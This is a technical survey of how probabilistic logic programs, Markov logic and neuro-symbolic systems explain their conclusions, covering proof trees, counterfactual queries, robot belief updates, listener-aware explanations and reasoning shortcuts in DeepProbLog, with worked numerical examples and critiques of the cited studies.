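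"Protected" has three proofs: an FFP2 mask, vaccination when the vulnerability rule fails, and vaccination of a young person. Contradicting all three requires one of the other three mask choices and a person who is either unvaccinated, a vulnerable adult, or vulnerable but neither young nor adult. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 branches, identical except for their records, so a reader would see the same proof many times. Vidal gives 12 branches, and 144 when two people must be unprotected, but the paper's own definitions and a later example give 9, and therefore 81 for two people.

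Choice expressions remove this repetition. A choice expression is a formula that joins recorded choices with "and", "or" and "not", so that "not an FFP2 mask" stands for the other three mask choices. Two expressions count as equal if they hold in the same worlds, which lets the computer simplify them with the ordinary laws of logic. The nine branches become one, and the program can print the contact proof as a tree, using an English phrase that the programmer supplies for each kind of statement. In condensed form, it reads:

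- Person 1 has covid because
  - person 1 had contact with person 2,
  - person 2 has covid, because person 2's test was positive, and
  - person 1 was not protected, because person 1 wore no FFP2 mask and was either unvaccinated or both vulnerable and not young.

The probability of this tree is no longer a simple product, because an unvaccinated person can also be vulnerable. A person is both not young and vulnerable with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so person 1 is unprotected with probability 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.48), or about 0.41. Multiplying by 0.36 for the rest of the proof gives 0.147. The user sees the test proof first, with probability 0.9, and then this one. Together they give the conclusion a probability of 0.915. Protection thus lowers the probability of the contact proof from 0.36 to 0.147, but that of the conclusion only from 0.936 to 0.915.

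Vidal proves that the method is sound and complete, meaning that the conclusion is true in a world exactly when that world contains at least one of the sets of choices the method returns. The theorem covers programs without function symbols in which each statement is either true or false in every world.

Vidal does not test whether people understand the trees, and mentions only a prototype "with promising results". Vidal also leaves the handling of evidence to future work, so the method cannot yet explain why a burglary has a probability of 36% once John has called.

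### When there are too many proofs to read

Kimmig and colleagues report that their implementation can combine tens of thousands of proofs into one probability, far more than anyone could read. Overlap between proofs makes the list even harder to interpret. In the original infection program, for example, the contact proof has probability 0.36 but adds only 0.036 to the conclusion's probability.

One option is to show only the best few proofs. This works well in the infection program, where the best proof alone accounts for 0.9 of the conclusion's 0.936 probability.

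Showing only the best few proofs works badly when many weak proofs support a conclusion. Suppose that any one of a hundred independent facts, each with probability 0.02, would prove it. The conclusion then has a probability of 87%, but the probability that at least one of the best five proofs holds is less than 10%. A reader who saw only those five would think the conclusion poorly supported. A display of the best proofs should therefore give this probability next to that of the conclusion. It should also avoid near-duplicates, such as five paths through a network that differ in one link.

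Another approach is to leave out steps. *Explanations as Programs in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Vidal, 2022) represents an explanation as a small program, which the computer derives from the original by merging rules. The user lists the kinds of statement that should stay visible, and the merging removes the others. For example, hiding person 2's infection could turn the contact proof into the single rule that contact with person 2 gives person 1 covid with probability 0.36. This is shorter, but the reader can no longer see that it depends on person 2's test, which may be the most doubtful part.

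Summaries can also group details instead of hiding them. Choice expressions do this without losing any detail, since the single expression describes the same worlds as the nine branches. Looser summaries lose some. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys explanations in answer set programming, a related rule language in which a program can have several solutions, called answer sets. It cites recent work in which clustering details helped people understand explanations, while omitting details reduced mental effort. That work did not concern probabilities. With probabilities, the computer would also have to calculate the probability of each cluster as a whole, because proofs in the same cluster overlap.

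### Ranking the rules behind one inference

Proofs suit programs with strict rules, but in Markov logic a conclusion can depend on many weighted rules, some raising its probability and others lowering it. In *Fine-Grained Explanations using Markov Logic*, Al Farabi, Sarkhel and colleagues explain such a conclusion by ranking the rules. Ranking them by weight would help little because the weights are the same for every query, so a spam filter would give the same reasons for every message.

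Their method measures each rule's effect on one query. It takes a world that agrees with the evidence and compares two versions of it, one with the query true and one with the query false. A rule's score is its weight times the change in its number of satisfied instances when the query goes from false to true. For example, suppose that Bob has two friends who smoke, and that Belle's rule that the friends of smokers smoke has weight 1.2. Both instances hold if Bob smokes and both fail if he does not, so the rule scores 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. If Bob also has asthma, a rule that people with asthma do not smoke, with weight 0.7, scores −0.7. The total is 1.7, and exp(1.7) is about 5.5, so the odds that Bob smokes are about 5.5 to 1.

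If some of the evidence is missing, the program uses Gibbs sampling. It repeatedly picks a statement whose truth is unobserved, redraws its value given all the others, and averages the scores over the resulting worlds. In general, the averaged scores no longer add up to the logarithm of the query's odds, though Al Farabi and colleagues argue that they do. For example, if a query has a probability of 50% in half of the sampled worlds and 99% in the rest, its overall probability is about 75%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 91%. With incomplete evidence, the scores are better read as a ranking than as a breakdown of the probability.

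Al Farabi and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses. One task was to predict which reviews Yelp had filtered out as spam. Some rules linked words to spam, and others linked reviews to each other. For example, one made a review more likely to be spam if the same person had written another spam review. The other task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones after the researchers had removed some words. The model could partly infer the missing words from the same user's other reviews. Its F1 score, which combines missed spam and false alarms, was around 0.7 on the spam task, and its accuracy was around 0.9 on the sentiment task.

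The user study had about 60 participants, all students or members of a machine learning club. One group rated the Markov logic explanations, which for spam were the five highest-ranked rules in English with their scores, and the other rated explanations from LIME, the surrogate method. Participants didn't know which method they were rating. The Markov logic explanations got higher average ratings for understanding, for trust, and for whether participants thought they could now classify new reviews themselves.

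Finally, the researchers asked whether participants wanted more explanation, wanted less, or found the amount right, and scored these answers as 1, 2 and 3. The average was 2.22 for Markov logic and 1.63 for LIME, with p = 0.03, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the groups did not really differ.

This is some evidence that people like explanations that mention relationships between reviews, but the comparison has problems. The scoring treats wanting more explanation as worse than wanting less, and reversing that order could change the result. The groups also judged explanations of different classifiers. In the spam task, LIME explained a support vector machine (a standard classifier) that used only the words in each review. Participants rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they could predict what the classifier would do. The five-rule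 display may also have hidden reasons against a conclusion, because the method lists rules from the highest score down, so a rule with a negative score, such as the one about asthma, comes last.

### Why a proof is not yet a cause

Vidal describes the proof trees as having a "causal structure". This is true of the inference, since each line follows from the lines beneath it, but those lines need not describe what causes the disease. The tree above includes the line "person 2 has covid, because person 2's test was positive". The positive test is a reason to believe that person 2 is infected, but the infection caused the positive test. If the test rule described a cause, spoiling person 1's test would cut that person's risk of covid from 0.936 to 0.36 in the original program, but in reality spoiling a test doesn't change whether the person is infected.

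In the strep program from the previous section, the rules go the other way, from the infection to the test result. Forcing the test to be negative leaves the probability of infection at 24.4%, as it should. Both programs can be useful for diagnosis, but only the strep program gives the right answer about tampering with a test.

Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, extend ProbLog to questions about what would have happened. Their example is a road next to a field with a sprinkler. It is spring or summer with probability 0.5, and the sprinkler is then on with probability 0.7. In autumn and winter it is always off. The probability of rain is 0.1 in spring and summer and 0.6 in autumn and winter. Rain or the sprinkler makes the road wet, and a wet road is slippery. Three similar questions have different answers:

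- If someone sees that the sprinkler is off, the road is slippery with a probability of about 48%. A sprinkler that is off suggests autumn or winter, when rain is common.
- If someone switches the sprinkler off, the probability is 35%. Switching it off reveals nothing about the season.
- If the sprinkler is on and the road is slippery, the probability that the road would have been slippery with the sprinkler off is 10%. The running sprinkler shows that it is spring or summer, when rain has a probability of 10%.

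To predict the effect of switching the sprinkler off, the computer deletes the rule that turns it on and calculates as usual. Deleting the rule is not enough for a counterfactual query, which asks what would have happened if the sprinkler had been off. In the changed program the sprinkler is never on, so the evidence that it was on has probability zero. Kiesel and colleagues solve this with two copies of the rules that share the same probabilistic facts. The computer adds the evidence to one copy and switches the sprinkler off in the other. It then calculates the probability of a slippery road in the second copy given the evidence in the first.

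This turns a counterfactual query into ordinary weighted model counting, and Kiesel and colleagues prove that the answers match those of Judea Pearl's standard theory of causation. The proof covers programs with unique solutions under every intervention, which includes all programs without circular rules. In tests on artificial networks with a limit of 30 minutes per query, they could handle moderately sized programs whose structure was not too complicated.

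A counterfactual answer can show whether a conclusion depended on a fact in its proof, which the proof alone does not show. In the example, "the sprinkler is on" proves that the road is slippery, and the counterfactual answer of 10% means that the road would probably have been safe without the sprinkler. If rain had been certain, the same proof would still have been valid, but the road would have been slippery even with the sprinkler off.

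All this assumes that the rules describe causes. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) examines when a program can be read that way. In their view, a causal explanation is a chain of rules such as "smoking causes people to carry matches", starting from premises that the program does not explain. Seeing matches in someone's pocket makes it more likely that the person smokes, but giving someone matches does not make them a smoker. They therefore require that adding an unobserved effect must not change the probability of its causes. They prove that ProbLog programs meet this requirement as long as no cycle of rules passes through a "not".

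A doorbell example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Anna hears the bell with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4, and each of them answers the door if they hear the bell and the other does not answer. If both hear it, the rules allow two outcomes, either Anna answers or Kilian does, and an established way of interpreting such programs gives each outcome the same probability. Overall, Anna answers with probability 5/12.

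Now suppose that Martina and Lukas are at the door and that if Anna answers, one of them gets a bar of chocolate. When both Anna and Kilian hear the bell, there are three outcomes, because Anna can answer and give the chocolate to either Martina or Lukas, or Kilian can answer. Giving these outcomes equal probability raises the overall probability that Anna answers to 1/2. If Martina decides in advance not to eat chocolate, it falls back to 5/12, so the probability that Anna answers depends on what can happen to the chocolate afterwards.

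Rückschloß and Weitkämper avoid this by working through the program in causal order. They first divide the probability between Anna and Kilian, then between Martina and Lukas, which gives 5/12 with or without the chocolate. They have implemented this interpretation. Markov logic violates the same requirement even when the rules contain no circle. As in the earlier example, adding a rule "if R then S" can lower the probability of R, even though S is supposed to be only an effect. A rule's high rank in Al Farabi and colleagues' method is therefore not evidence of a cause.

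A program can meet the requirement even if its rules are not causal. The infection program meets it because it has no circle through a "not", but its test rule runs from the effect to the cause. Recognizing this requires knowledge of infections and tests.

### Arguments and counter-arguments

*Understanding ProbLog as Probabilistic Argumentation* (Toni, Potyka and colleagues, 2023) treats a proof as an argument that other arguments can attack. An argument derives a claim from rules and assumptions, which include every "not" in the rules. Another argument attacks it by proving the opposite of one of its assumptions.

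In Vidal's larger program, the argument that person 1 caught covid from person 2 assumes that person 1 was not protected. "Person 1 was vaccinated" leads to an attack on that assumption. But vaccination protects only people who are not vulnerable, so "person 1 is vulnerable" attacks that attack and restores the original argument. Vidal's choice expression contains the same information, but here it is arranged as an objection and a reply.

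Each possible world makes some arguments available and rules out others. In each world, the method accepts the arguments that no argument attacks, then those that the accepted arguments defend against every attack, and so on. Toni and colleagues prove that the total probability of the worlds with an accepted argument for a query equals its success probability in ProbLog. Adding up the probabilities of the separate arguments can give too high a total, for the same reason that adding up the probabilities of proofs can. Toni and colleagues leave to future work how to design explanations based on these arguments and whether such explanations would increase users' trust.

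People might also ask why a program reached one conclusion rather than another. In an example from the survey by Eiter and colleagues, a program sells old donkeys unless they are musicians, and a separate rule bars donkeys over 21 from being musicians. A proof shows why a 25-year-old donkey was sold. Someone who asks why it was sold rather than made a musician needs to know about the age limit, without which it could have been a musician. Methods for answering such contrastive questions exist in answer set programming.

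No dedicated method explains why a solution is optimal, although a user can ask instead why no better solution exists. The most probable explanation is such an optimal solution, so a proof of the conclusion does not explain why that world is more probable than the others. There is also no dedicated method for explaining why a statement holds across a whole collection of solutions, and existing methods can explain it only one solution at a time. A success probability raises a similar problem, because it adds up the probabilities of many worlds in which the conclusion may hold for different reasons. Eiter and colleagues also found more methods than working software, and they conclude that people without technical expertise still lack easy-to-use tools.

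## Explaining decisions made over time, to listeners with other beliefs

In the examples so far, someone asks what follows from fixed evidence, such as a positive test or a call from John. A robot keeps getting new evidence as it moves and senses, and its actions change the facts. Someone who asks why it went through a door wants to know what it believed at that moment and how it came to believe it. That person's beliefs may also conflict with the robot's.

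### Beliefs as weighted histories

*Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 1999) gives a logical account of how such beliefs change. It extends the situation calculus, a language for describing actions in which a "situation" is the history of everything done so far. Rules state what each action changes. For example, an object is broken after an action if it was fragile and the action was dropping it, if the action was exploding a bomb next to it, or if it was already broken and the action did not repair it. The rule also implies that any other action leaves the object as it was, provided the modeller has listed every action that can affect it.

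Bacchus and colleagues treat a noisy action as one of several exact actions that a robot cannot tell apart. A robot that tries to advance 3 units may advance 2.8 or 3.2 instead. Likewise, it reads the value on its sensor but does not have access to the true value. The modeller gives each exact action a likelihood, which can depend on circumstances such as a slippery floor.

Every history that the robot considers possible has a weight. When an action extends a history, the new weight is the old weight times the likelihood of the action. The degree of belief in a statement is then

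Bel(statement) = total weight of the histories where it holds / total weight of all histories

Suppose a robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that a door is open, and its sensor is right 90% of the time. The robot senses twice and gets "open" both times.

| | Weight if open | Weight if closed | Belief that the door is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the first reading | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
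| After the second reading | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0.988 |

Bacchus and colleagues show that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the same numbers if sensing changes nothing in the world and the reading depends only on the fact sensed. They also give an example where careless use of Bayes' rule gives the wrong answer. A sensor can detect a book in a room only if the light is on, and at first all four combinations of book and light are equally likely. If the sensor detects the book, the light must be on, but updating only on "there is a book in the room" would leave the probability that the light is on at 1/2.

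The second door reading counts as full evidence only if its error is independent of the first reading's error. If the sensor sticks and repeats its first reading, a second "open" is certain whether the door is open or closed, so the belief stays at 0.9. The modeller can include this in the likelihoods, because they may depend on earlier actions, but must know that the sensor sticks.

### Answering from the record

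Suppose the robot goes through a door only if its belief that the door is open is at least 0.95. If asked why it went through, it can answer that two "open" readings raised its belief from 0.5 to 0.988. The same record can be used to explain why the robot did not go after the first reading, when its belief was only 0.9. If the second reading had been "closed", both weights would have been 0.045 and the belief would have returned to 0.5, so the robot would not have moved. After two "open" readings, the door will still be closed about once in 80 times. In those cases the explanation is still a correct account of the decision, even though the decision turned out badly.

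An explanation of why the robot sensed a second time must refer to the robot's beliefs about its own beliefs. In the logic of knowledge that Bacchus and colleagues use, a robot can know what it knows and what it does not know, so after the first reading it can take into account that 0.9 is below its threshold. It can also work out that a second "open" has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and would be enough to reach the threshold. Belle sees it as an advantage of such languages that a system could describe how its beliefs would change through further contact with the world, as well as which beliefs led to a decision.

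The explanation should also include the starting beliefs. In another example from Bacchus and colleagues, a robot initially gives probability 1/2 to being at position 10 and 1/8 to each of positions 8, 9, 11 and 12. Its sensor is exact half the time and otherwise off by one. After a reading of 11, the robot still considers position 10 the most probable, at 4/7, compared with 2/7 for position 11. This would look like a mistake to anyone who knew only the reading. A second reading of 11 makes the two positions equally probable.

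Moving makes the position less certain. Later in the same example, the most probable position has a probability of 62%. One inexact step forward lowers the highest probability to 40%, a step back lowers it to 33%, and a new reading raises it to 58%.

### When nobody knows the probability

The door example assumed a starting belief of 0.5. McCarthy and Hayes objected in 1969 that people ordinarily lack the information to assign such numbers, and their objection applies here too. They concluded that a formalism requiring the numbers would be "epistemologically inadequate", meaning roughly that people could not use it to express what they know. They also found it unclear how to give a statement about "all" or "some" things a probability that matches how convinced people are of it.

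One way to leave a probability partly unspecified, as Belle recommends, is to use a set of probability distributions instead of one. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes how to update such a set by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in it.

Suppose the robot knows only that the probability that the door is open lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and it should go through if the probability is at least 0.5. Some values in the range favour going and others favour staying, so the robot should explain that the evidence does not settle the choice. If it took the midpoint, 0.4, and reported that the door was probably closed, it would be making a claim that its evidence does not support. One "open" reading from the 90% sensor raises the range to between 0.69 and 0.93, which justifies going through whichever value is right. If the robot has to decide before taking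 a reading, it needs a further rule, such as staying put when in doubt, and should include that rule in its explanation.

More evidence does not always narrow the range. If the robot allows every starting probability between 0 and 1, then however many "open" readings it gets, some starting probabilities are close enough to 0 to stay below 0.5 after the update, so the modeller has to rule out some of them at the start.

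*Prime Implicants as a Versatile Tool to Explain Robust Classification* (Willot, Destercke and Belahcène, 2023) defines "explanations of doubt" for classifiers that use sets of probability distributions. Such a classifier prefers one class to another only if every distribution in the set supports the preference. An explanation of doubt is a minimal set of feature values that leaves the choice between two classes open whatever values the other features take. It can show early on that measuring more features of the same case would be pointless. Willot and colleagues doubt that it helps an ordinary user once all the features are known.

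They also argue that the user should know what kind of uncertainty is involved. A range of 0.49 to 0.51 suggests that the case itself is ambiguous. More data would probably not help, so the explanation should identify the features that make it ambiguous. A range of 0.2 to 0.6 suggests a lack of data, so the explanation should identify what data to collect.

### Fitting the explanation to the listener

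An explanation can be correct and still fail because the listener rejects one of its premises or does not know one of its rules. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, therefore distinguish two types of explanation. Monolithic explanations are self-contained and do not take the listener into account, while model reconciling explanations start from the system's estimate of what the listener believes.

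They represent beliefs as weighted statements, as in Markov logic. A monolithic explanation is a set of these statements that, if assumed true, makes the conclusion more probable. In one of their examples, with the door substituted for their letters, "the door is open" has weight 1 and "if the door is open, the robot can get through" has weight 2. The probability that the robot can get through is then 73%. It rises to 88% if the first statement is assumed true, to 79% if the second is, and to 100% if both are. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a similar definition in 1988, but for states of belief that do not yet contain the fact to be explained.

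Vasileiou and colleagues score explanations with two measures adapted from the statistician I. J. Good. For an explanation E of a conclusion C, they are

gain = log₂(P(C given E) / P(C))

power = gain + γ × P(E)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the explanation's own probability counts. In the door example, the gains are 0.27 for the first statement, 0.11 for the second and 0.45 for both. Gain alone cannot choose between explanations that guarantee the conclusion, because they all have the same gain, however improbable they are. Power favours the more probable one.

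As an example of a reconciling explanation, suppose the robot's model contains three statements: it is evening, the door is open, and an open door lets the robot through. The robot thinks the listener believes, with weight 2 each, that it is evening and that the door is closed in the evening. The listener's probability that the robot can get through is then 50%. Hearing only that the door is open would leave it at 50%, because the listener does not know that an open door lets the robot through. Hearing also that an open door lets the robot through would raise it to 100%, but the listener gives these two statements a joint probability of only 9.6%.

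The explanation therefore consists of statements to add, which make the conclusion more probable, and a belief to give up, here that the door is closed in the evening. If that belief is false, the joint probability of the added statements rises from 9.6% to 50%. The gain is the sum of the two improvements, log₂(1/0.5) + log₂(0.5/0.096), or about 3.38.

The power measure is open to question. Good's formula adds γ times the logarithm of P(E), so a very improbable explanation gets a large penalty. In Vasileiou and colleagues' version, improbability can lower the score by at most γ. For the listener just described, with γ = 0.5, their measure scores the two added statements higher (1.05) than the rule about open doors alone (0.60), whereas Good's formula scores the rule alone higher (0.07 against −0.69). For reconciling explanations, their measure also adds γ times the probability of the belief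 the listener must give up, so the score is higher the more firmly the listener holds that belief. This seems backwards if the aim is an explanation that the listener will accept.

### Finding the explanation

To find the smallest set of statements that guarantees a conclusion, the algorithm adds the opposite of the conclusion to the system's statements, which produces a contradiction. It then looks for correction sets, which are minimal sets of statements that can be taken out to remove the contradiction. Every explanation must include at least one statement from each correction set. The algorithm picks the smallest set that includes a statement from every correction set found so far and checks whether it guarantees the conclusion. If not, it finds another correction set and tries again.

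In the robot's model, the first correction set might contain only "the door is open". That statement is not enough, so the algorithm finds a second correction set, which contains only the rule about open doors. The statement and the rule together guarantee that the robot can get through. The algorithm never uses the statement that it is evening.

A second algorithm favours probable explanations. It finds the k most probable worlds in which the conclusion is true and keeps only the statements that hold in all of them. If these statements guarantee the conclusion, it searches them for an explanation. Otherwise, it drops the least probable world and tries again with the rest. The explanation it returns is at least as probable as the remaining worlds combined, but may not have the greatest power.

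Vasileiou and colleagues tested this on planning problems, scheduling problems and random formulas, using random weights and a 500-second limit. With k = 1, the method reduces to the basic search.

| Problems | Solved with k = 1 | Average time | Solved with k = 200 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 28 of 37 | 82.0 s | 31 of 37 | 45.2 s |
| Scheduling | 30 of 35 | 80.0 s | 30 of 35 | 37.2 s |
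| Random | 25 of 30 | 12.4 s | 25 of 30 | 1.6 s |

A larger k was faster because it left fewer statements to search. For reconciling explanations, the researchers made artificial listeners by deleting between 10% and 50% of the system's statements and damaging others. When the listener differed least from the system, the probabilistic method solved 28 planning problems, compared with 25 for a method that ignored probabilities. On random formulas it solved fewer, 21 against 27, because finding the most probable worlds took too long. The experiments measured speed and didn't give explanations to people, so they cannot show whether greater power means better understanding.

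### Costs and unknown listeners

The number of possible histories multiplies with each noisy action. If each action has three possible outcomes, ten actions turn one starting history into 59,049. Robots often avoid storing them all by keeping only a summary. When all errors follow a normal distribution, for example, an average and a variance are enough to describe the current belief exactly. But the summary does not show which readings produced the belief, so a robot that has to explain itself also needs a log. Bacchus and colleagues' account does not determine which of a thousand logged readings are worth mentioning.

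Reconciliation also assumes that the system's model is certain and correct. The robot's 98.8% belief that the door is open does not fit this assumption, and Vasileiou and colleagues describe reconciling two uncertain models as a significant challenge. If the system is wrong, a high-gain explanation may lead the listener to give up a true belief.

The method also needs the listener's beliefs in advance. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, try to learn them from a dialogue. Their program, Persona, starts by assigning equal probability to every possible world in its model of the listener. When the listener rates an argument, Persona converts the rating into a probability, divides it among the worlds where the argument's premises hold, and divides the remainder among the other worlds. The conversion differs from person to person because people tend to overweight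 small probabilities and underweight large ones.

In the study, an AI assistant discussed with each participant whether a fictional venue suited a company event. Participants rated its arguments, chose counterarguments from a list and ranked four views of the venue after each round. The analysis covered 184 people. Persona predicted their rankings in rounds two to four significantly better than versions without personal settings, but not in round five. It was no better than a simple update at estimating how strongly people believed each argument. Tang and colleagues did not test whether the learned beliefs led to better explanations.

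A probability in a listener model can also mean two things. If the robot assigns 50% to "the door is closed in the evening", the listener may be undecided, or may have a firm opinion that the robot doesn't know. An undecided listener may need only evidence about the door, but if the listener has a firm opinion, the robot should first ask what it is. Vasileiou and colleagues use both readings to motivate their approach, but their model represents both with the same single number.

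## When a neural network supplies the facts or writes the rules

The programs described so far start from statements such as "John called" or "the test was positive". A program that reasons about photographs needs something to turn pixels into such statements. Neural networks can do this, and language models can write the rules. In both cases, part of the explanation comes from a system whose workings people cannot easily read.

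### From an image to a fact

DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends ProbLog with neural predicates, statements whose probabilities come from a neural network. The standard example is adding two handwritten digits from MNIST, a widely used collection of digit images. The network takes one image at a time and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. A rule in the program adds the two digits. Each training example is a pair of images labeled with their sum but not with the individual digits.

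Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain that DeepProbLog calculates an answer's success probability as ProbLog does, with the network's outputs as the probabilities of the facts. Suppose the network gives these outputs for two images, and zero for all other digits:

| Digit | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
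| 8 | 0.1 | 0 |

Two combinations add up to 8. The first is 3 + 5, with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the second is 5 + 3, with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The program therefore gives the sum 8 a probability of 0.50.

Suppose the correct sum is 8. DeepProbLog can use the compiled circuit to calculate how much each input probability affects the probability of that sum. Raising the probability that the first image is a 3 by 0.01 would raise the probability of the correct sum by 0.006. The same increase for a 5 would raise it by 0.004. For an 8 it would have no effect, because the second image would have to be a 0, which the network gives zero probability. These rates of change are the gradients that training uses to adjust the network.

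The adjustment moves the network's probabilities towards those the digits have once the sum is known. Given a sum of 8, the first image is a 3 with probability 0.42/0.50, or 84%, and a 5 with probability 16%, so training pushes the 0.7 up and the 0.2 and 0.1 down. Training therefore tends to reinforce whatever reading the network already rates most probable, as long as that reading gives the right sum.

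The trained system can explain its answer with a proof: the sum is 8 because the first image shows a 3 and the second shows a 5. This is a built-in explanation, because the program got its answer by adding those digits. But the proof starts from the network's outputs, so it doesn't explain why the network read the first image as a 3.

A related method, the semantic loss, uses the rules only during training, to penalize a network when its predicted digits and sum disagree. The trained network then predicts the digits and the sum side by side, without doing the addition. If it outputs 3, 5 and 8, "8 because 3 + 5" describes how the outputs are related but not how the network arrived at the 8.

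### Right answers from the wrong digits

Now suppose that every image shows a 0 or a 1, and that the labels only record whether the two digits are the same or different. A network could learn to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True digits | Correct label | Digits the network reports | Label from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | same | 1 and 1 | same |
| 0 and 1 | different | 1 and 0 | different |
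| 1 and 0 | different | 0 and 1 | different |
| 1 and 1 | same | 0 and 0 | same |

The system labels every pair correctly, but its explanations always name the wrong digits. For a 1 followed by a 0, it explains that the digits differ because the first is a 0 and the second is a 1. Checking its labels on new pairs would not reveal the problem, because those labels would be correct too.

This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the system applies correct rules and reaches correct answers, but its concepts do not mean what their names suggest. The concepts are the human-named variables that the network predicts, here the two digits. The explanation has perfect fidelity to the computation, because the program did use the facts "0" and "1", but it is false as a statement about the images.

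Marconato and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, based on a set of dashcam images called BDD-OIA. The rule is that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time it should, but when there is only a pedestrian ahead, it gives a red light as the reason. If an engineer then reused the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows driving through red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on during emergencies even with pedestrians in the road.

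Safety checks can fail in the same way. Software can prove that a system always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is true, but the proof is of little use if the concept is false when a pedestrian is present.

A person who sees the image next to the explanation can catch these errors, since most people can tell a pedestrian from a traffic light. This is an advantage over an explanation in terms of pixels. It helps less when the concept is hard to see, such as a subtle sign of disease in a scan, or when nobody looks at the individual cases.

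Shortcuts have turned up in many test problems, and Marconato and colleagues conclude that they arise naturally in such benchmarks. They add that the frequency of shortcuts in real applications is hard to estimate. Shortcuts do no harm if users want only correct answers to the original question.

### Counting the shortcuts

The formal definition compares the true concepts with the ones that the network reports. Let α be the mapping from one to the other, so that α(0, 1) = (1, 0) in the second row of the table. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if it meets three conditions:

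- α differs from the identity, the mapping that leaves every combination of concepts as it is.
- The network is able to learn α.
- For every combination of true concepts g in the training data, the rules give the same label for α(g) as for g.

A mapping can also be random, for example if the network reports (0, 1) half the time and (1, 0) the other half. For DeepProbLog and similar systems, every random shortcut is a mixture of deterministic mappings. Under the theory's assumptions, if there are no deterministic shortcuts, a network that predicts the labels perfectly must also have the right concepts.

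The number of shortcuts depends on how the network processes its input. If it processes both digits together, it can output either (0, 0) or (1, 1) for each of the two "same" pairs, and either (0, 1) or (1, 0) for each of the two "different" pairs. So 2⁴ = 16 mappings label every pair correctly, and 15 of them are shortcuts. One of these shortcuts outputs (0, 0) for every "same" pair and (0, 1) for every "different" pair, so its first digit is always 0. If the network processes each image separately, the only shortcut left is the one that swaps 0 and 1.

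If M combinations of concepts can produce the same label, that label multiplies the number of mappings by M to the power M. For the driving rule with only pedestrians and red lights, three combinations mean "stop" and one means "go". This gives 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts, even if the training data include every combination.

The swap is relatively harmless once someone notices it, because exchanging the names of the two outputs corrects every explanation. But renaming cannot repair a network that gives several concepts the same output, such as one that outputs 6 for both fives and sixes, because both digits would still share a name.

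### Causes, and what more data can guarantee

According to Marconato and colleagues, the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the quantity that training optimises, and the kinds of mapping the network can learn.

The rules affect whether shortcuts are possible, because some labels narrow down the concepts more than others. If the label for two yes-or-no concepts is twice the first plus the second, each of the four combinations has its own label, so there are no shortcuts. If the label is instead "at least one of them is true", three of the combinations share a label.

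The training data affects whether a network can get sums right while misreading the digits. With only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network that reads each image separately could take the 4 for a 3, the 5 for a 6, the 3 for a 1 and the 2 for a 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every such shortcut. In the first, the 5 can only be read as a 5, which determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

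Another option, which Marconato and colleagues recommend, is to label each pair with its product as well as its sum. They state that only the correct reading then fits the two original examples, but a reading that exchanges 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 also fits, because it changes neither the sums nor the products. A third label, for whether the first digit is larger, would rule out this exchange.

More examples of the same kind may not help at all. Marconato and colleagues review a 2024 theorem by Xiao-Wen Yang and colleagues about the risk of a shortcut, defined as the expected error on the concepts minus the expected error on the labels. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to the truth, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The theorem applies to networks that can learn any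 mapping. If some label in the data is compatible with more than one combination of concepts, at least one such network has no error on the labels and unlimited error on the concepts. The network can therefore be completely certain of the wrong concepts however many labelled examples it has seen.

Restricting the network can produce a guarantee. Kaifu Wang and colleagues studied systems in which the same network reads each image separately. Their guarantee requires the rules to give different labels to different pairs of identical digits. Addition meets this condition, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 all have different sums. A rule that only labels pairs "same" or "different" fails it, because two zeros and two ones are both "same".

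With two images, the share of misread digits is then at most a constant times the square root of the share of wrong labels, as long as few labels are wrong. Cutting label errors from 4% to 1% therefore only halves the bound. Halving the permitted share of misread digits takes roughly four times as many training examples for sums of two digits and 32 times as many for sums of five. If the rules don't meet the condition, the network can misread every digit and still get every label right.

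The guarantee depends on the data including pairs of identical digits, because a network that reads threes as fives will add two threes and get 10 instead of 6, which reveals the error. The tiny data set with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 has no such pair, so it can have shortcuts even though its rule is addition.

### Labels and prototypes

The obvious remedy is to label some concepts as well as the answers. In the "same or different" problem with separate reading, one labelled image of a 0 rules out the swap. In the worst case, though, people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong.

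*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) needs far fewer labels because it changes how the network recognises concepts. The network turns each image into a point in a high-dimensional space. A concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples, and the closer a new image is to that prototype, the more probable the concept. Each training step uses both the rules and the image's similarity to the labelled examples.

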